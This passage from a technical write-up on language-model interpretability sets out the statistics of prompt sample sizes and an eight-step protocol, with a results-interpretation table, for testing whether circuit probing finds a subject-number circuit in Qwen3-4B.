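As for prompts, 1,000 of them give an accuracy near 50% a margin of error of about 3 points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.031.$$

This assumes that the prompts are independent, but template sentences often share nouns. If the 1,000 prompts contain 20 subject nouns with 50 prompts each, and results for the same noun have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts give about as much precision as 170 independent ones. The margin of error then grows to 7.5 points. Adding new nouns would reduce it more than adding sentences with the same nouns.

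Small drops in accuracy need care. Suppose removing a circuit makes a model wrong on 30 prompts it used to get right, and right on 17 it used to get wrong. Its accuracy falls by 1.3 points, the same drop that Goel and colleagues reported for their moral-decision model, but the margin of error is also about 1.3 points.

### A protocol for subject-verb agreement

Qwen3-4B would be a practical choice for a full test. It is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 Medium, and Punzo and colleagues have already searched it for a different variable, though it isn't one of the strongest open models. *CircuitKIT*, the software that Seth and colleagues released in 2026, can load Qwen models and intervene on them. Its 13 search methods don't include circuit probing, so someone would have to add it.

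1. **Fix the rules.** Run a pilot on Qwen3-0.6B, then publish the hypothesis, the thresholds and the analysis code. The hypothesis is that at least one block computes or carries the subject's number at the position before the verb, and that the model uses it to choose between "is" and "are".
2. **Write the prompts.** Use 200 nouns for the search and 200 different ones for testing. Prepare 2,000 template prompts for the search, and 1,000 template prompts, 1,000 harder constructed ones and 1,000 natural ones for testing. In the constructed prompts, the first noun and the last noun should each match the subject's number half of the time. Continue only if the intact model chooses the right verb in at least 90% of the template tests.
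3. **Search.** Train masks in all 72 blocks, ten times each, with different halves of the search nouns and slightly different starting values. Measure decoding on the test nouns and the overlap between repeated circuits.
4. **Run the controls.** Repeat the search 99 times with a random label for each noun. If a control circuit has a different size from the real one, add or drop the neurons closest to the cut-off until the sizes match. Search once more for the distractor's number, and once in each untrained copy.
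5. **Remove the circuits.** Set the neurons to their average activation, so that a steady signal survives. Compare the largest drop from the real circuits with the largest drop in each of the 99 control searches. Use full numerical precision, because Yavuz found errors of up to 0.5 logits with a common 16-bit format.
6. **Swap.** For each test prompt, insert the circuit's activations from ten sentences with the same subject number and ten with the other number. As a provisional standard, the second swap should move the preference at least halfway to its value in the other sentence, and the first should move it by less than a tenth of that distance.
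7. **Check other tasks and spare copies.** Measure the table of other tasks after each removal. Then remove all the circuits that decode number well, and restore them one at a time.
8. **Predict.** Use the results to predict the outcome of swaps on 1,000 unseen prompts, and compare these predictions with those from a linear probe.

The thresholds in this protocol are judgements, and the pilot might give good reasons to change them. For prompts of ten tokens, the real searches, the control searches and the removals on 1,000 prompts take about as much computation as running the model on 670 million tokens. That is roughly two days on one GPU that sustains 30 trillion operations per second. This estimate excludes the planting experiment, which involves training a set of models.

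The results could combine in many ways, and most of them would support something weaker than "this circuit computes the subject's number".

| Pattern of results | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Decoding works on new nouns, removal does more harm than every control, only the different-number swap changes the verb, and unrelated tasks survive | The circuit carries the subject's number, and the model uses it to choose the verb |
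| The same, but only when the subject is the first noun | The circuit tracks the first noun |
| The same on templates, but not on natural text | The circuit is real but narrow |
| Decoding works, single removals do little, and joint removal is very harmful | Several blocks hold copies of the number |
| Decoding works, but neither single nor joint removal does harm | The model can probably do without this information when it chooses the verb |
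| Setting the neurons to zero does harm, but average values and swaps do not | The model needs a steady signal from these neurons |
| Both kinds of swap do similar harm | The neurons carry something else that matters, or the swap disrupts the model |
| Circuits from shuffled labels do as much harm as the real one | The search finds influential neurons whatever the label |
| Repeated searches find different neurons, but the circuits are interchangeable | The computation is real, but this set of neurons is not unique |
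| Decoding fails, but removal does harm | The neurons matter for an unknown reason |
| The search finds nothing, and it also misses many planted variables | No conclusion about whether the model uses the subject's number |
| The search finds nothing, but it finds nearly all planted variables, including the messy ones | The model probably doesn't compute the number in a form that circuit probing can detect |
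| A linear probe predicts the swaps equally well | Circuit probing adds a location but no better predictions |
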